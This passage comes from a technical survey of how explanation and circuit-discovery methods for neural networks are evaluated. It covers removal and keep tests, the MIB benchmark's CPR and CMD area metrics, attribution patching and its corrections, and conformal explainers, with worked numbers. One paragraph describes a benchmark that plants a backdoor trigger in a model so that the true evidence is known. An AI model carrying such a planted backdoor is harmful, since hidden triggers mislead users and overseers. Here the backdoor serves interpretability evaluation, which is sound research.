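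Let c be the size of the most important group. By the theorem, the removal score rises or stays level up to s = c, and falls once s exceeds both c and βd/α. In a simple case with 100 features and default settings, removing any of the 30 features in the top group lowers accuracy by 0.02, and removing any other feature has no effect.

| Features in explanation | Features removed | Expected number from top group | F-Fidelity score | Drop when removing all |
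|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 10 | 7.5 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 10 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

From 20 features on, the experimenter always removes ten. Beyond 30, some of those ten are unimportant, and the score falls. The ordinary curve also bends at 30, but distribution shift could hide the bend by increasing the drop further as more features are removed.

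One end of the flat stretch comes from the model. The experimenter chose the other, at βd/α (here 20 features), and changing β moves only that end. Zheng and colleagues tried this on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, with the digit resized to cover 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the picture. The flat stretch began or ended near the true size, although the corners were rounder than in theory.

A digit on a plain background is close to the ideal case. When importance declines gradually, the settings alone can produce the peak. In an additive model, once the cap applies, the expected score is βd times the average contribution of the features in the explanation. Each weaker feature added lowers that average, so the curve peaks where the cap begins to apply. In the ten-feature example, the curve peaks at two features under the default settings. Raising β to 0.2 moves the peak to four, although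 the model and the ranking stay the same.

A turning point that stays in the same place when β changes is therefore evidence of a distinct group of important features. But it gives the size of the most important group, and that group may not be enough to reproduce the prediction. The theorem also requires a correct ranking, which is what a comparison of methods is meant to establish.

### Is added noise a fair stand-in for real differences?

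Ranking a noisy map above a clean one is a serious failure, so the test is good at exposing bad measures. Passing it is weaker evidence that a measure is good, because noise also makes a smooth map speckled. A formula that measured only speckle, without running the model, would probably put the six versions of a Grad-CAM map in the right order. The blurring experiments show that some measures respond strongly to speckle. The noise test can't distinguish a measure that detects faithful explanations from one that prefers smooth maps.

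The known order also depends on the starting map being good. If that map is no better than random, adding noise doesn't make it worse, so there is no correct order to recover. Zheng and colleagues started with Integrated Gradients for text and sensor data. Hooker and colleagues had found Integrated Gradients no better than random on photographs, though their test had its own problems.

Real methods differ in more than their amount of noise. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) compared eight methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients came first on deletion and seventh on ROAD. RISE came sixth on deletion, second on ROAD and first on insertion. Integrated Gradients scores single pixels, while RISE produces smooth maps. The disagreement therefore fits the pattern above, in which scattered gaps disrupt a network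 that wasn't trained on them, but ROAD can fill them in from neighbouring pixels.

Zheng and colleagues also compared two real methods, Grad-CAM and a plain gradient map. Grad-CAM had better F-Fidelity scores on Tiny-ImageNet for both removal (0.229 against 0.202) and keeping (0.055 against 0.105), and it also scored better on both tests with 500 ImageNet photographs. They had expected this because Grad-CAM's maps are more focused. But nobody knows which method is actually better, and a score biased toward smooth maps would give the same result.

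A harder test would damage explanations without changing their texture, for example by shifting a Grad-CAM map sideways or swapping it for another image's map. The damaged map would be as smooth as the original and, at equal size, would remove the same number of pixels, so a measure could detect the damage only through the model's response.

Experimenters can also test attribution methods on a model built so that they already know what evidence it uses. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses models with a planted backdoor, a pattern that makes the model predict a chosen class. Restoring the clean pixels under the pattern reveals almost nothing about that class, so the mask leaks little information. However, a planted pattern may be easier to find than the evidence in an ordinary photograph.

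## Circuits in language models: scores integrated over circuit size

The same procedure used on parts of a model's input, such as pixels, words and graph nodes, also works on its internal connections. The experimenter scores every connection, keeps the highest-scoring ones, which form a circuit, and tests whether the model still behaves the same way.

The standard example task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a language model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A transformer, the usual design for language models, consists of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word separately. The input to each of these nodes is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, so an edge runs from every node to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019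 model with 117 million parameters, has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures an edge's importance directly, but it needs a second, counterfactual input. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves the model about equally likely to choose Mary or John. The model then runs on the original sentence, except that one edge takes the value it had in the counterfactual run. The effect of the swap is the change in a metric m, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". (A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting the scores to probabilities.) Testing every edge of GPT-2 small this way takes 32,491 runs per sentence.

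Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes slopes. For an edge from node u to node v,

score = (u's output on the original − u's output on the counterfactual) × slope of m with respect to v's input

If u's output is 2 on the original and 0.5 on the counterfactual, and m rises by 0.4 for each unit of v's input, the score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The swap should therefore lower m by about 0.6, so the edge helps the model choose "Mary". (Real outputs are lists of numbers, so the calculation multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products.)

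The slope describes m only near the original value. If m is flat there but changes further along, the score is close to zero even though the swap has a large effect. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over several points between the counterfactual input and the original, as Integrated Gradients does for pixels. They call this edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The version without averaging is EAP. A variant, EAP-IG-activations, moves each layer's outputs step by step instead of the input, which takes longer because every layer needs its own series of runs.

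### The faithfulness ratio, CPR and CMD

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for comparing such methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. To test a circuit C, they run the model on the original input while every edge outside C carries its counterfactual value. This is a keep test in which all the replacement values come from one matched input. With N for the whole network and ∅ for the network with everything replaced,

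faithfulness of C = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Suppose the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for the alternative by 4 in the whole model, 0 in the fully replaced model, and 3 in the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3/4, or 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is the sufficiency gap (1 logit) as a share of the gap for an empty circuit (4 logits).

For each method, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. It joins the points with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule) and reports two areas, with relative size running from 0 to 1:

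CPR = area under the faithfulness curve

CMD = area between the faithfulness curve and 1

CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher values are better. It has no upper limit, because a circuit that leaves out the edges that reduce the preference for "Mary" can have a stronger preference for "Mary" than the whole model does. CMD stands for integrated circuit-model distance, and its best value is 0. Mueller and colleagues introduced both metrics because earlier studies had used "faithfulness" to mean both how well a circuit performs the task and how closely it matches the model.

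The two areas also treat negative scores differently. The benchmark adds edges in order of signed score for CPR and absolute score for CMD, so each method has two rankings and two curves.

### One size axis for edges, nodes and neurons

Some methods score whole nodes, and others score single neurons, which here means single entries in a node's list of outputs. To compare them with edge methods at equal size, Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count:

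size of C = sum, over the edges in C, of the share of the sending node's neurons that C includes

A node with 100 outgoing edges adds 100 to the circuit's size if the circuit includes the whole node, but only 25 if it includes 192 of the node's 768 neurons. Dividing the circuit's size by the number of possible edges gives its relative size.

This makes node circuits large, since a node that matters through only three of its 100 edges still adds all 100 to the circuit's size. Counting them all is fair in one respect, because keeping a node in this test restores everything it sends out. Mueller and colleagues run their node methods on single neurons, because at the smallest sizes one whole node would exceed the limit and the circuit would be empty.

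### Tasks, models and results

The benchmark's four tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a hard set. The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The results cover eleven combinations of task and model. Researchers can develop methods on a public test set and submit them for scoring on a private one.

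The table shows six combinations from the public test set. In each cell, the first number is CMD (lower is better) and the second is CPR (higher is better).

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Gemma | MCQA, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | ARC easy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.69 / 0.30 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.74 / 0.26 |
| Activation patching, edges | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | — | 0.36 / 0.85 | — | — |
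| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.06 / 1.29 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.80 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.04 / 3.20 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.00 / 0.99 | 0.11 / 1.04 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.03 / 2.07 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.00 / 0.98 | 0.30 / 0.71 |
| Attribution patching with IG, neurons | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.26 / 1.52 | 0.18 / 0.77 | 0.18 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 0.26 |
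| Information flow routes | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.22 / 0.89 | 0.64 / 0.36 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | — | 0.20 / 1.17 | — | — |

The information flow routes method scores an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input, without swapping anything. UGS trains a mask over the edges to preserve the model's output while keeping few edges. Dashes mark combinations that took too long or needed too much memory.

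Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs does best on average. They find that node-level methods do poorly on both CPR and CMD, and attribute this to how much each node adds to the circuit's size. The node-level methods do perform poorly on CMD, but on the multiple-choice questions the neuron method had a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs, with 1.71 versus 1.64 for Gemma and 1.87 versus 1.05 for Llama.

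A method's two rankings can perform very differently. For Qwen on IOI, EAP's scores give a CMD of 0.15 when ordered by absolute value, which is far better than random, but a CPR of 0.26 when ordered by signed value, which is no better than random.

Activation patching measures the effects that EAP only estimates. On Qwen, its CPR was at least as good as EAP's, but its CMD was much worse. One explanation from Mueller and colleagues is that activation patching is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples. Another is that it swaps one edge at a time, which may not predict what happens when thousands of edges change together, as with the two dogs in the photograph.

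### What the area rewards

Mueller and colleagues integrate over circuit size so that the comparison doesn't depend on a single threshold, but the choice of axis still determines how much each size counts. On a linear axis, circuits with 20% to 100% of the edges take up 80% of the range, while those with up to 5% take up 5%.

The trapezoidal rule gives each measured circuit a weight equal to half the distance between its two neighbours on the axis. For the circuit with 20% of the edges, the weight is (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2. The two circuits at the ends get half the distance to their only neighbour. The table compares these weights with those on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from 0.1% to 1% is the same as from 10% to 100%.

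| Circuit size | Edges in GPT-2 small, at most | Weight on a linear axis | Weight on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| 0.2% | 64 | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| 1% | 324 | 0.75% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 649 | 2% | 11.7% |
| 5% | 1,624 | 4% | 11.7% |
| 10% | 3,249 | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 6,498 | 20% | 11.7% |
| 50% | 16,245 | 40% | 11.7% |
| 100% | 32,491 | 25% | 5.0% |

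The random baseline confirms that the benchmark's size axis is linear. Random circuits in GPT-2 have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. The trapezoidal rule gives exactly these scores if circuits recover nothing at the first nine sizes and everything at 100%. The CPR of 0.25 is then the area under the straight line between the last two points, at 50% and 100%. Half of the model's edges, chosen at random, therefore recover almost nothing on this task.

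Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance, since larger circuits are harder to interpret. Circuits with 1% and 2% of the edges together have 2.75% of the weight in the CMD. If a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the edges and were perfect from 5% on, its CMD would be 0.034, which rounds to the 0.03 reported for four methods on GPT-2 in the results table. Those methods may do far better than this at small sizes, but we can't tell from their CMD.

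The linear axis can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose method X has a faithfulness of 1 at every circuit size except 50%, where it overshoots to 1.2. Method Y has a faithfulness of 0 at sizes up to 5% and 1 from 10% on. X needs only 32 edges to reproduce the model's behaviour and Y needs about 3,000, but Y has the better (lower) CMD, 0.074 against 0.080. On a logarithmic axis, X would score 0.02 and Y 0.62.

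CPR has the same weights. The whole network always contributes 0.25, so a CPR of 3.20 means that the weighted average faithfulness of the other nine circuits was about 3.9. Most of the weight on those nine belongs to the circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges. A method can therefore raise its CPR a lot by keeping harmful edges out of very large circuits, regardless of how faithful its small circuits are.

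A logarithmic axis has problems of its own. The weight it gives to small circuits depends on where it starts. Sizes up to 5% take up 57% of the range if the axis starts at 0.1%, and 67% if it starts at 0.01%. It also gives the step from 32 to 64 edges as much weight as the step from half the network to all of it, so a few edges chosen by luck could decide a comparison. Testing large circuits can also be useful, because they show whether a method ranks the harmful edges correctly. But for anyone who wants a circuit small enough to study, the curve itself, or the size a method needs to reach a chosen level of faithfulness, is more useful than the integrated score.

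### The 2025 shared task and newer methods

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits.

One team averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG scores. This hybrid ensemble had the best CPR for GPT-2 on IOI, at 2.43, and for Qwen on MCQA, at 1.19. Another team kept EAP-IG scores but changed how it chose edges. It recomputed the scores on resampled training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. It then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the top positive edges and chose the rest by absolute score. It also solved an optimisation problem instead of adding edges one by one. A third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its CMD on IOI, where lower is better,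 was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.57 for Qwen.

Arad and colleagues compare scores from two different test sets when they say that all the submissions match or beat the strongest baselines. The submissions ran on the private set, while the baseline scores are identical to the public-set results in the original benchmark paper. On IOI, the edge-selection team's CPR improves on the public EAP-IG-inputs scores for GPT-2 (1.89 against 1.85) and Qwen (1.71 against 1.63), but not on the private ones that Mueller and colleagues also report (1.89 and 1.73). The team still leads on the private set for Llama (2.39 against 2.04), and the hybrid ensemble also keeps its IOI leads there.

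Larger gains came from changing how the scores are calculated. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) starts from how an attention head divides its attention among words. Suppose it gives half to each of two words that carry the same information. If an experimenter suppresses either word, the head shifts its attention to the other, and its output stays the same. The slopes are also close to zero, even though both words matter.

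GIM alters the backward pass so that the slopes approximate the effect of suppressing several such words together. It also corrects a double count that arises when the network multiplies two values that depend on the same input. For example, if an input of 3 feeds two factors, 4 × 3 and 5 × 3, their product is 180. The slope at that point is 120, so the estimated effect of setting the input to zero is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change. GIM halves the slope at each such multiplication.

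Across the eleven combinations, GIM has an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, and the two have about the same CMD. The researchers suggest that GIM is better at telling positive edges from negative ones, which affects only the signed ranking. The average of an unbounded score can depend on one or two tasks, but GIM also had the highest CPR in ten of the eleven combinations.

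*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers during the backward pass. RelP's average CMD on the five Llama tasks was 0.08, the same as plain EAP's.

Their other experiments suggest that the benchmark may start at too large a size. For choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, about 200 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. That is less than 0.05% of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at each word, while the benchmark starts at 0.1%. The comparison is loose because this test replaced only MLP neurons and left the attention heads intact, which makes it easier for a small circuit to reach high faithfulness.

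Arora and colleagues also ran a removal test, which circuit researchers call completeness. They replaced the circuit's own neurons and checked whether the preference for the right verb disappeared. The benchmark has no such test, so a circuit that includes only one of two interchangeable pathways can still get a perfect CMD.

### Edges that work against the answer

CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components with strong negative effects. For example, a model might have three components that contribute −4, +3 and +3, giving an output of 2 against a baseline of 0. The table shows the effect of adding them in different orders, starting from the empty circuit.

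| Order | Faithfulness with one, two and three components | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| By absolute value: −4, +3, +3 | −2, −0.5, 1 | −0.67 | 1.67 |
| By signed value: +3, +3, −4 | 1.5, 3, 1 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Mixed: +3, −4, +3 | 1.5, −0.5, 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Ordering by absolute value correctly puts the most influential component first but gives the worst CMD. A method that wrongly scored the −4 component near zero would put it last and get a better CMD.

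A circuit that contains the −4 and nothing to balance it does behave very unlike the model, so CMD's penalty is accurate for the circuit, though misleading about the ranking. In a network with thousands of edges, positive and negative edges enter the circuit together, so the problem is probably milder than in this example, at least at the large circuit sizes that account for most of the area. The edge-selection team's mixture of positive and high-magnitude edges resembles the mixed order, but it doesn't always work. For Llama on MCQA, the team's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs, although its CPR was higher.

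CPR avoids this penalty, but it gives higher scores to circuits that do the task better than the model they are supposed to explain, such as a circuit with a faithfulness of 3. This is useful for finding the components that support an ability, but explaining why the model sometimes answers "John" requires edges whose removal raises the score.

### How the experimenter switches edges off

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers switch off parts of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices: how finely to divide the model; whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths; what values to put in; at which words to put them in; whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to alter the circuit or everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same six choices.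 In its tests on published circuits, small changes in these choices could shift the faithfulness score considerably.

Some choices in how a circuit is tested change what the test measures. Replacing a value with its average over many similar sentences removes what varies between them but keeps what they share, such as the grammar. Replacing it with zero removes both, and can push the model into a state it never normally reaches. The choice of starting sentence also matters. If the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted sentence and restores the circuit's nodes, information from the clean sentence can leak out through edges that don't belong to the circuit. If the experimenter runs the clean sentence and corrupts everything outside the circuit, the information can only travel through the circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on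 the method of testing it.

Mueller and colleagues accept this point and fix the counterfactuals for every instance in the benchmark. All methods are therefore tested the same way, and each replacement is a value that the component takes on some input. Scores are comparable within the benchmark, but the ranking could still differ under another rule.

The fixed rule also favours methods that use the same rule. Computing EAP scores from average values instead of counterfactual ones raised CMD on IOI from 0.03 to 0.29 for GPT-2 and from 0.06 to 0.25 for Gemma. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test uses counterfactual values. The optimised masks for the brain scans had the same advantage. Testing the finished circuits with average values as well would show how much of the difference depends on using the same kind of values for scoring and testing.

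### When attribution patching gets an effect wrong

The scores can also be inaccurate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names in the Mary-and-John task. Measured by activation patching, the head has the seventh-largest effect of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads by attribution patching would leave it out.

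The error arises because the slope changes between the two values. If the metric were a² and a rose from 1 to 3, the true change would be 8, but the slope at the start is 2, which gives an estimate of 4. Zhang and Wang add a term for the curvature, which supplies the missing 4 in this example. In a real network, this term has to account for everything downstream of the component, and computing it takes one extra backward pass. For large swaps, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and correct each one. A single correction moves the name-detecting head from 27th to 12th.

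Such errors may not matter much for most circuits. On this task, plain attribution patching already found 95% of the true top 20 heads, and the correction raised that to 100%. On the benchmark, though, the corrected scores with five steps beat both EAP and EAP-IG-inputs on CPR and CMD in five of six combinations of model and task, all except Gemma on IOI.

These results also suggest that activation patching's poor CMD for Qwen on IOI is more likely due to the small number of examples than to measuring the effect of one edge at a time. The five-step method approximates the same single-edge effects and has a CMD of 0.018, compared with 0.49 for activation patching in the original benchmark. This comparison needs some caution because scores can differ between runs of the benchmark. Plain EAP had a CMD of 0.04 on this combination in Zhang and Wang's run, while Mueller and colleagues report 0.15.

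Scoring single components accurately and finding good circuits are still separate goals. Zhang and Wang checked scores for individual attention heads against activation patching and found GIM significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Yet GIM's CPR matches or exceeds that of their five-step method in all six combinations that both papers cover. GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several components together, so it is good for choosing a circuit but poor at predicting the effect of swapping a single component.

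### A model with a known circuit

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer to perform the IOI task with a circuit they had specified, so they could check the rankings against the true edges. They measured the probability that a true edge scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 when scores are random.

| Method | Known circuit |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with average values | 0.78 |
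| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Activation patching, edges | 0.28 |

The methods rank differently on this small model than on the full-sized ones. EAP-IG-inputs, the best method on average on the full-sized models, only ties with information flow routes, and EAP with average values beats EAP with counterfactual values. This is the only test in the benchmark whose result doesn't depend on a replacement rule or on how much weight each circuit size gets, but a model with six layers and 24 attention heads, trained to contain one particular circuit, may not be representative of ordinary language models.

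## Fixing the quality and reporting the size needed

Someone who wants a circuit small enough to study can read a size curve the other way round, by choosing a level of quality and looking up the size:

size at target q = the smallest k for which the k highest-ranked features reach quality q

Reporting the size needed avoids having to choose weights for small and large subsets, but the result of a comparison can depend on q, as it did for methods C and D in the ten-feature example.

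### One curve, two verdicts

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, further trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens, one normally and the other adversarially. In adversarial training, an attack shifts the numbers that represent each word to raise the model's error, and the model learns to predict well anyway. Both copies still chose the right name in over 99% of the Mary-and-John sentences. Elimadi ranked each copy's edges with EAP-IG and measured circuit faithfulness at 16 sizes, using 200 sentences.

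| Edges kept | Faithfulness, standard model | Faithfulness, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The area under the curve favours the standard model, at 0.87 against 0.60. The sizes needed for a target give a different picture:

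| Target faithfulness | Edges, standard model | Edges, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Both readings are correct, because the curves cross between 512 and 1,000 edges. Elimadi computes the area under each curve on a logarithmic axis, where a perfect curve would score about 10.4. The standard model gains 0.38 over the other model on circuits of up to 512 edges and loses 0.11 on larger ones. Its lead therefore comes entirely from sizes at which neither model's circuit recovers more than 73% of the behaviour. On a linear axis, the same measurements give areas of about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the other, which reverses the order.

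The logarithmic area suits an analyst who will look at a few hundred edges at most and wants them to recover as much as possible. The size at 95% suits one who wants a nearly complete account and needs to know how many edges it requires. Elimadi regards anything below 85% faithfulness as a partial subgraph, not a circuit, and so bases the claim about circuit size on the higher targets.

### Flat curves and coarse grids

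The standard model's curve is almost flat from 1,000 edges, where faithfulness is 0.87, to 8,000, where it is 0.91. Raising the target from 85% to 92% therefore raises the number of edges needed from 1,000 to 16,000. Because both curves are flat, a small difference in faithfulness between the two models also means a large difference in the size needed. Over the same range, their faithfulness never differs by more than 0.08, but the number of edges they need differs fourfold at one target and eightfold at another.

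Elimadi's other task, which asks for a year later than one given in the sentence, has an even clearer case. The standard model reached 0.94 with 2,000 edges, just short of the 95% target, then dipped to 0.87 with 4,000. Its recorded size is therefore 8,000, against 2,000 for the adversarially trained model. (The two models are not equally good at this task, so Elimadi doesn't rest the main claim on it.)

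The grid of sizes also adds uncertainty because each size is about double the one before. A reported 16,000 means the model needs more than 8,000 edges and at most 16,000, and a reported 2,000 means it needs more than 1,000 and at most 2,000. The true ratio at 95% could therefore be from about 4 to 16. At 85%, where the table shows a tie, one model could need almost twice as many edges as the other.

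Even these ranges assume that a curve doesn't reach the target and then fall below it between two tested sizes. The adversarially trained model's curve drops from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000. If faithfulness has to stay at 95% or above at every larger size tested, that model needs 8,000 edges, and its advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold. With a 90% target, this stricter rule doesn't change the sizes needed.

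The pattern held for five more adversarially trained models, which all needed 2,000 edges at 95%. But they were all compared with the same standard model, so they provide little evidence about whether that model's 16,000 is typical. A pair trained on a second body of text provides better evidence. In that pair, the standard model needed 8,000 edges and the adversarially trained model needed 2,000. Elimadi did not repeat the measurement with other sentences or another standard training run, and the curve is so flat that a slight change could move the result by a step or more.

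The study also compares models rather than attribution methods. The circuit size needed to reach a target quality depends on both the model and the method. Adversarial training may make a model's gradients smoother, and EAP-IG might then simply rank that model's edges better. The rule for building circuits also affects the results. When Elimadi rebuilt the circuits so that the chosen edges stayed connected, EAP-IG's area on the Mary-and-John task rose by 0.81, three times the difference between the two models.

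### Other studies that fix a target

The choice of target matters less when the curves don't cross. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with most weights set to zero and looked for the smallest circuits that could do simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. At every target they set, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. This too is a comparison of models, and they trained a new mask for each target instead of cutting one ranking at different places.

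Some inputs don't reach the target quality at any size tested. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests circuits of up to 50 neurons on 16 prompts and reports a median size of 12 for 95% faithfulness, which one prompt didn't reach within the limit. An average would require inventing a size for that prompt, whereas the median can be calculated knowing only that the size is above 50. The paper also reports results at a fixed 20 neurons. At that size, 14 of the 16 circuits pass the keep test at 95%, but removing the circuit cuts the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less for only 11, so a size that is enough for the keep test can be too small for the removal test.

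Grids can be much coarser than Elimadi's. *GKnow* (2026) searches in steps of 10,000 edges for the smallest circuits that recover 80% of performance, so it would report the same size for circuits of 900 and 9,900 edges.

Arora and colleagues compared three attribution methods for scoring the edges between neurons in a single model. RelP did best, passing 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, a tenth of the candidates. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) also adds features in ranked order until they are sufficient, and uses the number needed to measure the ranking's accuracy. It counts a set of features as sufficient if every case in the dataset with the same values for those features gets the same prediction. If no other case shares those values, the set passes automatically, so a ranking that puts unusual values first can look better than it is.

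### Conformal explainers

All these sizes describe inputs the experimenter has already tested. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, wanted a cut-off that would also work on new images, with a failure rate chosen in advance. They borrowed conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to decide how cautious to be with the next one. For a confidence level of 95%, the steps are:

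1. Compute attribution scores for a separate set of calibration images.
2. For each image, find the highest threshold at which the remaining pixels alone still give the original class, with a fixed baseline value in place of the others.
3. Choose a cut-off that about 95% of these thresholds reach or exceed.
4. For a new image, keep every pixel that scores at least the cut-off.

Nobody has to mark the right explanation on the calibration images, because the model's own prediction serves as the check.

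The guarantee requires the new image to come from the same source as the calibration images. The highest threshold that works for the new image is then equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs, and has at most about a 5% chance of falling below the cut-off. Otherwise, the new subset contains the smallest thresholded subset that preserves the class.

However, a set of pixels that contains a sufficient subset may not itself be sufficient. The extra pixels can change the prediction, as the word "dull" did in "fun, not dull", and the proof doesn't rule this out. The results suggest that this matters. On five of the six datasets, the best-performing version of the procedure preserved the class less than 95% of the time in 20 of 25 combinations of dataset and method, with a low of 90%. The version that selects single pixels went as low as 78.7%. These figures exclude the sixth dataset, playing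 cards, because its fidelity figures for four methods repeat FastSHAP's digit for digit at four confidence levels, which looks like a copying error.

That best-performing version standardises each image's scores to the same mean and spread, and keeps whole patches that contain enough high-scoring pixels. The table gives the average share of the image that this version kept at 95% confidence. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to masked copies of the image, while FastSHAP trains a network to predict them in one forward pass. "Gradient × input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value.

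| Dataset | KernelSHAP | FastSHAP | GradientSHAP | Plain gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.944 | 0.268 | 0.592 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Playing cards | 0.928 | 0.570 | 0.904 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| Dogs and cats | 0.957 | 0.283 | 0.308 | 0.305 | 0.330 |
| Imagenette | 0.950 | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.479 | 0.499 |
| Flowers | 0.957 | 0.900 | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Pets | 0.953 | 0.547 | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.724 |

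FastSHAP needed the smallest subsets on every dataset except flowers. The methods didn't all preserve the class equally often, so this doesn't compare sizes at quite the same quality, but on Imagenette FastSHAP had both the smallest subsets and the highest fidelity.

On Imagenette, the average share of the image that KernelSHAP kept was 0.950, with a standard deviation of 0.219. This is the largest standard deviation possible for shares between 0 and 1 with that average, and it occurs only if nearly every value is 0 or 1. KernelSHAP must have kept practically the whole image about 95% of the time and practically nothing otherwise. This meets a 95% target without identifying which pixels matter.

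Higher confidence requires keeping a larger share of the image. For FastSHAP on the animal pictures, the share rises from 0.149 at 85% confidence to 0.186 at 90%, 0.268 at 95% and 0.516 at 99%. The same cut-off has to work for nearly all images, so the difficult images determine how much of the easy ones is kept.

The sizes also depend on the scale of the scores, as with any shared threshold. Standardising the scores does not change their ranking within an image, but it reduced GradientSHAP's share on Imagenette from 0.641 to 0.384, while fidelity fell only from 97% to 94%. An experimenter who cares only about rankings could calibrate the relative size in step 2 instead of the threshold.

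Alkhatib and Lowry also tried calibrating a cumulative score. For each calibration image, this version records the total score of the top pixels needed to preserve the class. It then adds pixels to a new image's subset until their total score reaches the calibrated amount. This version generally produced the largest subsets. On the flower images, four of the five methods kept 99% of every image, the largest size the search allowed.

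### Smallest and merely irreducible subsets

The smallest sufficient subset may not be among those that a ranking produces. Bassan and colleagues give a model with three features that outputs 1 if

x₁, or (x₂ and x₃)

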